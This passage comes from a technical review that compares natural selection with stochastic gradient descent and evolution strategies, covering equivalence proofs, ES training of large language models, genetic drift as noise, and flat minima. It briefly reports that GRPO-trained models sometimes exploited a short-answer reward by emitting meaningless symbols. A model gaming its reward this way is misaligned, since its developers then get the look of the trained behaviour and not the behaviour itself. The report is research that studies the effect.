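Sourbut then extends the argument to populations. If mutations are rare, the fixation probability can replace the selection rule. If many mutations spread at once in an asexual population, they compete, and one lineage's success eliminates the others. Gene mixing lets the mutations spread separately. If the fitness function is fixed and each mutation has a tiny effect, one mutation does not alter the value of another, and each eventually spreads to the whole population or disappears. The total change is then a sum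 of mutations, each of which follows the gradient on average.

The extension is a sketch, and it assumes that genes mix completely and that the population never splits into species. It also excludes alleles with large, non-additive effects, such as the sickle-cell allele, which selection can keep at an intermediate frequency. Sourbut acknowledges that none of the original assumptions holds fully in nature. In particular, DNA is a sequence of discrete letters, so a gradient is not strictly defined on it.

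### nostalgebraist's objections

Sourbut described the result as a proof that selection is equivalent to SGD under certain conditions. The writer nostalgebraist replied that SGD means gradient descent with a particular kind of noise. This noise comes from the choice of training examples. Suppose two parameters have no effect on the average loss, but every training example pushes both up or both down. SGD always moves them together, while mutation in Sourbut's model moves them independently.

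Sourbut answered that a less simplified model could produce such correlations, for instance if each generation faced an environment drawn from a range of possibilities. This seems right, because if all the competitors face the same environment, selection follows that environment's gradient, just as Kucharavy and colleagues' algorithm follows the gradient of one batch. But mutation still adds independent noise unless the number of mutants is very large. Sourbut later accepted that the proof does not show that the noise is equivalent.

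nostalgebraist also objected that in Sourbut's model the learning rate can depend on the length of the gradient, whereas in plain SGD it does not, and asked when it would be constant. Sourbut thought this unimportant, since Adam and other common algorithms rescale their steps too. nostalgebraist countered that engineers keep inventing such algorithms because the differences matter, so whether a difference can be ignored depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

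In the results above, the learning rate depends largely on whether a mutation's chance of success jumps as its effect passes through zero. If there is no jump, small steps are proportional to the gradient. This is true of the Metropolis rule and the rules for large and small populations, even though the first two have a kink at zero. A rule that jumps at zero, such as keeping only improvements, gives steps of constant length.

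A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that Sourbut's theorem is correct but reveals little about evolution in particular. In the model, mutations have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, so only the gradient could give the average step a direction. Almost any local search with such steps would also follow the gradient on average. Shoji and colleagues similarly show that nearly every process that steadily lowers a loss is gradient descent with some preconditioner.

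### What "equivalent" can mean

The theorems match different parts of SGD:

| Result | Average step along the gradient? | Step proportional to the gradient? | Same noise as SGD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelam and colleagues, Metropolis rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whitelam and colleagues, improvements only | Yes | No, constant length | No |
| Canonical equation, fixed landscape | Only if mutations favor no direction | Yes | No |
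| Kucharavy and colleagues | Yes, with unlimited mutants | Only if the radius is set that way | Yes, with unlimited mutants |
| Sourbut | Yes | Depends on the selection rule | No |

Whitelam and colleagues can justifiably call their process equivalent to gradient descent with white noise because their equation specifies both the average step and the noise. Sourbut's proof supports the weaker claim that selection follows the gradient on average when mutations are tiny and the landscape is fixed. Only Kucharavy and colleagues obtain SGD itself, but they need more mutants than any population or computer could supply.

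All of these equivalences hold only in a limit, and the two processes differ when steps are finite. An SGD step depends only on the slope at the current point, but a mutant's success depends on the loss where it lands. For the loss (θ − 3)² at θ = 2.99, a mutation improves the loss only if it lands between 2.99 and 3.01. With σ = 0.1, about 8% of mutations do so, compared with half on a straight line of the same slope.

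Whitelam and colleagues infer that networks trained by the two methods will also generalize equally well. That follows if the methods produce the same networks, as they nearly did in the small-mutation tests. The inference does not extend to networks trained with SGD, because batch noise may affect which minimum they reach.

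## Evolution strategies as gradient estimators

An evolution strategy (ES) scores many randomly perturbed copies of a parameter vector and combines all of them into a single step, whereas Whitelam and colleagues' algorithm accepts or rejects one mutation at a time and Kucharavy and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the best of several. On average, the ES step follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the score, even when the perturbations are large.

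### The algorithm and its identity

Each step starts from one parameter vector θ, the parent. The algorithm makes N copies of it and adds a different perturbation, σε, to each. The entries of ε are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the perturbations. The algorithm then scores the copies and moves the parent by an average of the perturbations, weighted by the scores.

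The smoothed score at θ is the average score of all the copies that the algorithm could draw there. By Stein's lemma, which also underlies the Lande equation, its gradient is:

gradient of smoothed score = average of (score × ε) ÷ σ

The right-hand side contains no derivatives, so the method works even if the score jumps, as it does when a grader marks answers right or wrong.

Suppose the score is −(θ − 3)², θ is 1, σ is 0.1, and two copies have ε = 1 and ε = −1. Their scores are −3.61 and −4.41, so score × ε ÷ σ is −36.1 for the first and 44.1 for the second. The average is 4, the true slope. The two numbers are far apart because the scores share a large component, which is multiplied by ε values of opposite sign. If we first subtract the mean score, −4.01, both numbers become 4. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the long-run average, because the perturbations average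 to zero, but it can make the estimate much less noisy.

The versions for language models usually also divide by the standard deviation of the scores. If z is a copy's standardized score and α is the step size, then:

change in θ = α × average of (z × ε)

### Early results

Natural evolution strategies, which Daan Wierstra and colleagues introduced in 2008, treat candidate solutions as samples from a distribution and adjust both its mean and its spread. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI fixed the spread and adjusted only the mean. Their version rivaled reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated robots.

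Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how closely such steps follow the true gradient, using a network with 3.3 million parameters and the MNIST digits. With 10,000 copies per step, the estimated gradient had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient for the same batch. Yet after 2,000 steps, the network classified 97.0% of test images correctly, compared with 98.7% for SGD. Adding enough random noise to SGD to produce the same correlation made its accuracy follow almost the same curve as that of ES. Noisy SGD nearly matched ordinary SGD once the correlation reached 20%, which ES needed about 274,000 copies to achieve.

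Those perturbations were small, but with larger ones the difference between the score and the smoothed score matters. Suppose one peak has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a height of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. If σ is 0.3, smoothing reduces their heights to 0.32 and 0.77, so the broader peak becomes the higher one. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested ES on a hill with a hole at its summit. With a large σ, the parent settled in the middle of the hole, where the score was lowest, because most of its copies landed on the high ground around the hole. They also trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk. Random changes to the parameters did less damage to the networks trained by ES than to equally good ones trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning.

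### Thirty copies for billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train language models with up to eight billion parameters, which had seemed far too many for this method. They perturbed every parameter and used only 30 copies per step. One task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. ES raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with three billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best result from reinforcement learning, with GRPO, was 32.5%. Across seven models, the average gain was 36 percentage points for ES and 21 for GRPO.

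Later comparisons found a smaller advantage for ES. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer four-billion-parameter model on Countdown and reached 74.5% accuracy with GRPO, 75.1% with 100 steps of ES and 78.6% with 300.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. GRPO sometimes learned to produce meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. ES did not, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids such exploits because most perturbed copies of a model that uses an exploit would score badly. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single task.

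The number of copies ES needs depends on the score and the model. With pass-or-fail scoring, many copies receive the same score and provide no information about direction. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling* also identifies a problem with standardizing scores in small populations. With two copies, the standardized scores are always 1 and −1, whether the original scores differ by 0.001 or by 0.5, so a meaningless difference moves the parent as far as an important one. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models needed fewer copies. After 300 steps, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the training score by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with three billion.

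### EGGROLL and updates that are not gradients

Ordinary ES needs a separate random number for every parameter of every copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the perturbation of each weight matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices. In the simplest case, rank one, each thin matrix is a single list of numbers, so a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. The researchers also trained a language model from scratch in integer arithmetic, with populations of up to about a million.

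However, the identity behind ES relies on normally distributed perturbations, and these products are not normally distributed. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that the average update is guaranteed to be the gradient of some function only if the perturbations are equally likely to point in every direction, which low-rank perturbations are not.

A simpler example shows that the estimated slopes may not be the slopes of any function. Suppose the score is cos(x + 2y), and each perturbation changes either x or y by 1 or −1. The true slopes are −sin(x + 2y) for x and twice that for y. The estimated slopes are −sin(x + 2y) multiplied by sin 1 ≈ 0.84 for x and by sin 2 ≈ 0.91 for y. If a function's slopes always have the ratio 0.84 to 0.91, the function and its slopes can depend only on 0.84x + 0.91y. The estimated slopes have this ratio but depend on x + 2y, so no such function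 exists.

Kaya and Hashemi also construct a score with a peak that rank-one EGGROLL moves away from on average, even though it remains a peak after smoothing. The example only works if the perturbations are large enough that the curvature changes substantially between the parent and its copies. If the score is quadratic, EGGROLL's average update is exactly the gradient, and for other smooth scores the error specific to low rank shrinks in proportion to σ² divided by the rank. The problem does not seem to prevent useful training, since Kaya and Hashemi's faster version has the same average update and improved models with up to 14 billion parameters.

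### When every copy is worse than its parent

If the score is −(θ − 3)² and the parent is at θ = 2.99, copies at 3.09 and 2.89 score −0.0081 and −0.0121. Both scores are worse than the parent's −0.0001, so an algorithm that keeps only improvements would reject both copies. But the difference between their scores, divided by the 0.2 between their positions, gives the correct slope, 0.02, so ES moves toward the peak.

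*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that this also happens in language models. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, which has seven billion parameters, on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 30 copies per step, σ = 0.001 and the same 800 problems for every copy. At first, many copies outperformed the parent. Partway through training, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. They saw the same pattern in another language model and in an image classifier with 60,000 parameters.

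The copies are worse because the score curves downward around the parent. To measure this, Dailey and colleagues perturbed saved models from the training runs, each in 300 random directions and at several distances. Before training, the average score hardly changed with distance. After 500 steps on Sudoku, copies at the distance used in training scored several standard deviations below the parent.

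The scores of bad copies are still informative because random perturbations in billions of dimensions all have almost the same length. Curvature therefore lowers every copy's score by a similar amount, and subtracting the mean removes this shared loss. The remaining differences indicate which directions are better. In the experiments, directions that did relatively well at large distances also tended to do so at small ones.

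Smaller perturbations produced some copies that were better than the parent, but training made much less progress. A language model's score fluctuates irregularly as its parameters change, and over short distances these fluctuations hide the real differences between directions. The best σ is large enough to limit the effect of the fluctuations but small enough to limit the effect of curvature. In the researchers' mathematical model, most copies at this σ are worse than the parent unless the curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

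### Signal and noise

Dailey and colleagues divide the ES step into a signal, which points along the gradient, and noise at right angles to it. Let u be the component of a perturbation along the gradient, a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If the score is linear and has no fluctuations, a copy's standardized score is also u. The copy then contributes u × u along the gradient, which averages 1, so the expected signal is:

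signal = α

In each of the other d − 1 directions, where d is the number of parameters, the copy contributes u multiplied by an unrelated random number. This product has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over N copies reduces the variance to 1/N, and adding up all the directions gives a typical length of:

noise = α√((d − 1)/N)

With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it, so the angle between the step and the gradient is about 89.996 degrees.

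Adding copies reduces the noise but does not change the expected signal. The signal is also the same on steep and shallow slopes, as in Whitelam and colleagues' improvements-only algorithm. Fluctuations and curvature make a copy's score a less reliable indicator of u, which weakens the signal but barely affects the length of the noise.

*Hyper-ES* argues that such poor alignment makes ordinary ES ineffective and unstable for language models, and recommends searching a much smaller set of directions. This may well be more efficient, but the successful runs show that poor alignment does not by itself prevent progress.

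### Why the noise costs so little

On a flat or evenly sloping landscape, sideways movement does not change the score. If the score curves downward, the average loss from the noise is about:

α² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions) ÷ 2N

For a perturbed copy, σ² replaces α²/N in the formula for the average loss. In the language model experiments, α was half of σ and N was 30, so the parent loses 1/120 as much as a copy on average.

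Suppose curvature lowers every copy's score by 10 points, while the slope makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Practically no copy will outperform the parent. But the parent still improves by about 0.42 points, because it gains 0.5 from the signal and loses 10/120, or about 0.08, to the noise.

This also explains why 30 copies can be enough. Once the loss from noise is small compared with the gain, adding copies shortens the step but hardly improves the result. On Sudoku, the improvement per step leveled off at around 30 copies. As training approaches a peak, the slope becomes shallower and the gain shrinks, but the loss from noise does not, so progress eventually stalls.

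Dailey and colleagues then tested whether averaging is necessary. At each step, they selected only the best of the 30 copies and shortened its perturbation to the length of a normal ES step. The model improved, but clearly less than with ES. The formulas for a linear score may explain why. The best copy's perturbation has a component of about 2 along the gradient, but shortening the perturbation divides this by √30. The resulting step has about as much noise as an ES step but only 37% of its signal.

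Their formulas support describing ES in high-dimensional spaces as gradient ascent on a smoothed score, with a very large amount of mostly harmless noise. This is more modest than their own description of it as a new paradigm, different from gradient descent. The more surprising discovery is that language models tolerate so much noise.

### How ES-trained models differ

If most of each step is random, the parameters should drift away from their starting point. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the squared distance after T steps is about α²Td/N. For their runs, with α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 copies and d of about four billion parameters, this predicts a distance of 87. The measured distance was also 87, compared with 1 for GRPO. After training on four tasks in turn, the distance was 173 for evolution strategies and 1.8 for GRPO.

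The ES and GRPO updates were almost at right angles to each other, but models with parameters partway between the two trained models also performed well. This suggests that most of the ES movement was in directions that hardly affect these tasks. Ba and colleagues found that ES moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. They could reverse most of the individual parameter changes, starting with the smallest, and keep most of the improvement.

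A direction that does not matter for one task may matter for another, so this movement could damage existing abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports such damage. Ba and colleagues reply that those experiments covered only one model and a small training set, and they find little forgetting in their own experiments.

Hoy and colleagues found mixed results. After four tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, scores rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. As a Llama model trained on three tasks after Countdown, its Countdown accuracy fell from 37% to 20% with ES but rose slightly with GRPO. ES also forgot more of the earlier tasks when each task lasted 300 steps instead of 100. Large parameter changes evidently do not always cause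 forgetting, but long ES runs seem to increase the risk.

ES may have an advantage when a model can make several attempts at a problem. Ba and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics problems and tested them on six tasks. The average results were:

| Training | One answer correct | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 80.6% |
| GRPO | 50.3% | 79.5% |
| ES | 49.0% | 81.5% |

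GRPO improved the accuracy of single answers more than ES did, but made it slightly less likely that at least one of 32 answers would be correct. This fits the tendency of softmax gradients to concentrate probability on fewer solutions. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also reports that ES preserves a broader range of solutions than reinforcement learning. The differences in the table are small, and ES may have preserved more variety partly because it changed the models' answers less, but that would not explain why ES slightly outperformed the original models over 32 attempts.

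### How ES departs from natural selection

According to the Lande equation, selection on a population with normally distributed traits also moves the trait mean along the gradient of a smoothed function. If all traits are fully heritable and vary equally and independently, one generation of selection moves the mean in the same direction as an average ES step on the same fitness function, but the two processes diverge after that step.

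ES discards all the copies and makes new ones around a single updated parent, whereas the survivors in a natural population reproduce and pass on their differences. Zhang and colleagues note that nature does not combine hundreds or thousands of individuals at once to produce the next starting point.

ES with a fixed σ also restores the same variation in every direction after each step. Its preconditioner therefore cannot come to resemble the inverse curvature, as that of a population under selection sometimes can, and its copies cannot gather on a narrow peak. Natural evolution strategies can adjust their spread, so they are closer to a natural population in this respect.

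The third difference is that ES moves the parent away from unsuccessful copies. Suppose lower values of θ are better, and two copies have ε = 1 and ε = 3. Their standardized scores are 1 and −1, so ES moves the parent by α × (1 − 3) ÷ 2 = −α, in the opposite direction from both copies. Organisms cannot have a negative number of offspring, so selection between these two copies could only produce a mean between them.

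A large asexual population with a single common type stops improving if every new mutant is worse, but ES can still improve. The ES parent is more like the mean of a sexual population, which need not match any living individual. If fitness curves downward in many traits, an organism with exactly the mean traits could be fitter than every living individual, and selection could still move the mean toward higher fitness. The original evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, was closer to the asexual case. It kept the better of one parent and one offspring, so it would have stopped improving wherever every offspring was worse.

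## Genetic drift compared with the noise of stochastic gradient descent

Natural selection and SGD are noisy because each works from a sample, whereas an evolution strategy is noisy because it perturbs the parameters at random. A finite population is a sample of its parents' generation, and a batch is a sample of the training data. A larger sample reduces the noise in both cases, but the two kinds of noise are distributed differently and disappear under different conditions.

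### Drift as sampling

In the Wright–Fisher model, the simplest model of drift, each of N haploid offspring copies a randomly chosen parent. If allele A has frequency p, an offspring carries it with probability p. Counting 1 for an offspring with A and 0 for one without, each draw has a variance of p(1 − p). The new frequency is the average of N independent draws, so:

variance of the change in p = p(1 − p) ÷ N

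Starting from p = 0.5, the standard deviation after one generation is 0.05 if N is 100 and 0.005 if N is 10,000. Nothing pulls the frequency back toward 0.5, so the changes accumulate until one allele is lost. A new mutation usually disappears quickly. *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), a textbook chapter, calculates that it has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, and that a 10% advantage lowers this only to 33%.

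Real populations drift more than idealized populations of the same size, because some individuals have far more offspring than others and because mutations close together on a chromosome tend to spread or disappear together. Biologists therefore replace N with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. The chapter's estimates of Ne range from about 10,000 in some vertebrates to more than 100 million in many bacteria, although an average bacterial species has roughly 10²¹ members.

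### Fixation and the drift barrier

Kimura derived the chance that a mutation eventually takes over. For a single copy with advantage s in an idealized haploid population, it is:

fixation probability = (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

| Population size | Neutral mutation | Advantage of 0.001 | Disadvantage of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.10% | 0.90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.20% | about 1 in 240 billion |

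The advantage makes a mutation 1.1 times as likely as a neutral one to take over the small population, and 20 times as likely to take over the large one. When Ns is large, the fixation probability is close to 2s, so even beneficial mutations usually die out.

Selection has little effect on a mutation if s is well below 1/(2Ne), or 1/(4Ne) in diploids, a limit called the drift barrier. As a trait improves, the remaining improvements may become too small for selection to favor effectively, and harmful mutations with equally small effects accumulate. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a later chapter of the same textbook, therefore predicts that among species under identical selection, those with larger Ne will have more refined traits.

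Useless DNA is a good example, because copying it takes energy. By the chapter's formula, 1,000 extra base pairs reduce the fitness of a small bacterium by about one part in a million, which is far above the barrier if Ne is 100 million. In an organism whose cells are a hundred times larger, the same DNA reduces fitness by about one part in a hundred million, and selection cannot remove it if Ne is 10,000.

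### Sella and Hirsh's Boltzmann law

Because harmful mutations sometimes take over, a population never settles permanently on the best genotype. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out how often it has each genotype in the long run:

probability of a genotype ∝ probability without selection × e^(ν × log fitness)

This has the form of the Boltzmann law in physics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially as its energy rises, and falls less steeply at higher temperatures. Negative log fitness corresponds to energy, and 1/ν to temperature.

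The number ν is roughly proportional to population size. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, give ν = N − 1 for the Moran model, in which individuals die and are replaced one at a time. For the Wright–Fisher model, ν is approximately 2(N − 1), because drift per generation is half as strong as in the Moran model. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives N − 2 for another replacement rule.

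The law follows because, in the long run, a population must switch from genotype 1 to genotype 2 as often as it switches back. The rate of each switch is the product of the share of time spent at the starting genotype, the mutation rate and the fixation probability. Suppose genotype 2 has an advantage of 0.001 and mutation is equally likely in both directions. If N is 100, the table shows that the beneficial mutation is about 1.22 times as likely to fix as the harmful one, so the population must spend 1.22 times as long at genotype 2 as at genotype 1, or 55% of the time. If N is 10,000, it spends all but about one part in 500 million of its time at genotype 2.

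Sella and Hirsh concluded from this balance that, in the steady state, beneficial and harmful mutations spread through the whole population equally often, contrary to a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution. Each harmful mutation is less likely to spread this way than a beneficial one, but a well-adapted population produces more harmful mutations.

The number of genotypes matters as well as their fitness. Suppose one genotype has 1,000 rivals that are each 0.1% less fit. In a Wright–Fisher population of 1,000, the best genotype is about seven times as probable as any single rival, but the population spends 99% of its time at one of the rivals. A population of 10,000 has the best genotype nearly all the time. Sella and Hirsh describe this trade-off with a quantity called free fitness. For a group of equally fit genotypes that mutation alone would make equally common,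 free fitness is log fitness plus 1/ν times the logarithm of their number.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- Mutations are so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arises at the same locus.
- Recombination separates the locus from the rest of the genome.
- Fitnesses are constant and do not depend on which other types are present.
- Without selection, mutation would produce equal flows in both directions between every pair of genotypes.
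- Population size is steady, or fluctuates quickly around an average, and the population has had time to forget its starting point.

The requirement that mutations be rare is probably the hardest to meet. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* calculates that beneficial mutations must arise less than about once per hundred generations, and that a stretch of 100,000 functional sites is already near this limit. In populations of *E. coli* kept for 60,000 generations, many mutations spread at the same time.

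*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* compares the model to an ideal gas because it ignores interactions between mutations. This criticism seems too strong, since Manhart and colleagues allow any interactions within the locus. The paper's objection to treating population size as inverse temperature is more persuasive, because the probabilities depend only on the product of population size and another factor, which could differ between environments.

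### Temperature in SGD

The variance of batch noise follows from the same argument about averages. If a batch contains B independently drawn examples, then:

noise covariance = covariance of the per-example gradients ÷ B

Suppose half the training examples have the loss (θ − 2)² and half have (θ − 4)². The average loss is (θ − 3)² + 1. At any θ, the two slopes lie 2 above and 2 below the average slope, so the slope has a variance of 4 for a single example and 4/B when averaged over a random batch of B examples. With a learning rate of η, each step adds 4η²/B to the variance of θ, while the average slope pulls θ back toward 3. The two effects balance when the variance of θ is about η/B. If η is 0.1, θ fluctuates around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for single examples and 0.03 for batches of 100.

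If these fluctuations follow a bell curve, the result is a Boltzmann law in the loss with a temperature of 2η/B. The factor of 2 is specific to this example, but *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports the same proportionality to η/B in other special cases, such as noise that is equal in all directions. Loss differences much smaller than the temperature have little influence on which parameter values SGD visits most often, just as fitness differences below the drift barrier have little influence on evolution.

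Doubling the batch size should therefore reduce the noise as much as halving the learning rate. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) notes that engineers can often increase the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate and get similar training and test curves. This supports the idea that η/B sets the noise level but does not show that a Boltzmann law holds.

The continuous-time version of this theory depends on how the batch size B is treated as the learning rate η goes to zero. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) keeps η/B fixed while both go to zero, although a real batch must contain at least one example. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) keeps B fixed. The noise then vanishes in the limit, leaving ordinary gradient descent, so the fluctuations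 can be studied only by multiplying them by √(B/η).

### Where the temperature picture fails

A single temperature requires equally strong noise in every direction. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites Chaudhari and Soatto's 2018 result that SGD's long-run distribution is a Boltzmann distribution in the training loss only if the noise has this property.

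According to *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), the variance of a parameter near a minimum is approximately the learning rate times the batch noise variance, divided by twice the curvature. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10 and another has a curvature of 0.1, and η/B is 0.01:

| Per-example noise variance (steep, shallow) | Parameter variance (steep, shallow) | Implied temperature (steep, shallow) |
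|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0005 and 0.05 | 0.005 and 0.005 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0.005 and 0.005 | 0.05 and 0.0005 |

When the noise is equal in a steep and a shallow direction, SGD spreads out more along the shallow one, as a Boltzmann law requires. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, SGD spreads equally in both directions and has no single temperature. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* rejects a general match between SGD and Bayesian inference for the same reason. The match would require a particular relation between noise and curvature, which changing one learning rate cannot produce.

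The noise also changes as the network learns. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) defines temperature more loosely, as the rate at which SGD trades training loss for a wider spread of weights. This temperature changed smoothly with the learning rate in models too small to fit all the data, but quickly dropped to zero at low learning rates in models with more than enough parameters. The experiments used plain SGD and did not vary the batch size, so they do not establish what happens with Adam, Muon or other batch sizes. Large runs also change the learning rate during training, so they may never reach a steady state.

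### The matrices behind the noise

For continuous traits, drift has a simple covariance matrix. The next generation's mean is an average over a finite sample of parents, so the genetic covariance matrix G gives:

covariance of drift in the trait means = G ÷ Ne

*ch15 Notes*, which accompanies an evolution textbook, points out that the drift of a trait's mean does not depend on the trait's genetic basis. With the earlier matrix for two correlated traits and an effective population size of 100, the standard deviation of the drift per generation is 0.042 in the direction where both traits increase or decrease together, but only 0.014 in the direction where one increases as the other decreases.

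The same matrix multiplies the selection gradient in the Lande equation. Suppose that, for a single trait, the log of mean fitness has curvature k at a peak. Each generation, selection removes a fraction Gk of the trait's distance from the peak, and drift adds a variance of G/Ne. Selection and drift balance when the variance is 1/(2Ne × k). G cancels because a larger G makes the trait drift more but also return faster.

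With several traits, the cancellation gives a Boltzmann law in log mean fitness with an inverse temperature of 2Ne. This holds however uneven G is, as long as G stays constant.

In SGD, the learning rate multiplies the gradient, while the differences between training examples determine the noise, so the two need not cancel. A preconditioner proportional to the inverse of the gradient covariance would restore the Boltzmann law if both matrices were constant, but they change over a whole training run.

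### When the noise stops

The variance p(1 − p)/N is zero when p is 0 or 1, so drift stops when the population has no variation left. Selection stops then too, and the surviving allele may be the less fit one.

Batch noise stops when every example's gradient is zero. Suppose the two kinds of example have the losses (θ − 3)² and 3(θ − 3)² instead. Both losses are zero at θ = 3, and the variance of their slopes is 4(θ − 3)², so the noise fades as θ approaches 3. A network that fits every example can therefore stay at its minimum even at a constant learning rate. Language models usually cannot fit every example, partly because similar passages continue in different ways, so their gradient noise persists.

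The end of genetic drift is not evidence that a population is well adapted, whereas a network that fits every example has at least succeeded on its training data.

### Survival of the flattest

Evolution can favor genotypes whose mutational neighbors are nearly as fit, even over genotypes with higher fitness. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes the classic demonstration, in which Wilke and colleagues used computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They took pairs of these digital organisms with a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The organism adapted to the low rate copied itself faster, but the other won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did it less harm. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports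 that researchers later extended the work to viruses that infect bacteria.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a fast type has a fitness of 1 and every mutation kills its offspring, while a slow type has a fitness of 0.9 and only a fifth of its mutations are lethal:

| Share of offspring that mutate | Surviving offspring, fast type | Surviving offspring, slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
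| 12% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The calculation leaves out chance, so drift cannot be the cause. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* similarly argues that at high mutation rates the flattest type is the fittest, because resistance to mutations is part of its fitness.

Flat types can lose to steep ones. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep populations beat flat ones in every pairing except one, where the mutation rate was close to the highest that the steep population could withstand. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* finds that population size also affects the mutation rate at which the advantage switches.

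Drift favors flat regions in a different way. Under Sella and Hirsh's law, equally fit genotypes are equally probable, whether they lie on a broad plateau or a narrow peak. The plateau as a whole is more probable because it contains more genotypes.

### The flat-minima debate

Training may tend to find flat minima because they take up more of parameter space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) distinguishes this claim from the claim that flat minima generalize better.

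The argument that SGD spends more time near flatter minima because they occupy more space resembles the one about plateaus. If two minima are equally deep but one has 10% less curvature in each of 1,000 directions, SGD under a Boltzmann law would spend more than 10²⁰ times as long near the flatter one. But SGD generally doesn't follow a Boltzmann law in the loss, and a training run may be too short to visit both minima. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* also distinguishes several meanings of flatness, which coincide only when noise and curvature have a special relationship.

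The claim about generalization dates to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarizes their reasoning. At a flat minimum, the parameters can be stored with less precision, so the network has a shorter description and is in that sense simpler. Comparisons of networks trained with different batch sizes have supported the claim.

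The best-known objection is that curvature can differ between parameter settings that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, but the largest curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling weights in this way can make many real networks' minima look arbitrarily sharp.

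Researchers have responded with measures of flatness that rescaling does not affect. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites some of these measures, along with a 2025 paper by Han and colleagues, *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*.

Other recent work challenges the claim more directly. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs problems in which flat minima generalize poorly and sharp ones generalize perfectly. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat regions, can also fail on such problems. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimization often led to sharper minima in large experiments, sometimes with better generalization. They suggest that a sharp minimum may simply reflect a function with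 tighter boundaries between categories.

Constructed problems can refute a universal rule but not a tendency. The large experiments are stronger evidence that the tendency is also unreliable. Flatness may still help when the networks being compared are otherwise similar. Kucharavy and colleagues' proposal that flatness reflects robustness instead of generalization is compatible with these results, but none of them tests it directly.

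### Different environments as batches

In the standard models of genetic drift, all the organisms live in the same environment, so nothing corresponds to the differences between training examples. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025) add a counterpart in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*. In their model, each individual encounters a randomly chosen microenvironment, and its offspring encounter new, randomly chosen ones. Immune cells that meet different fragments of a virus are a possible example.

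Suppose one genotype always has a fitness of 1, while another has 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Their average fitness is the same, but the second has a variance of 0.25. If f is average fitness and V is its variance across environments, the effective population size when selection is strong and mutation weak is approximately:

effective size = N ÷ (1 + V/f²)

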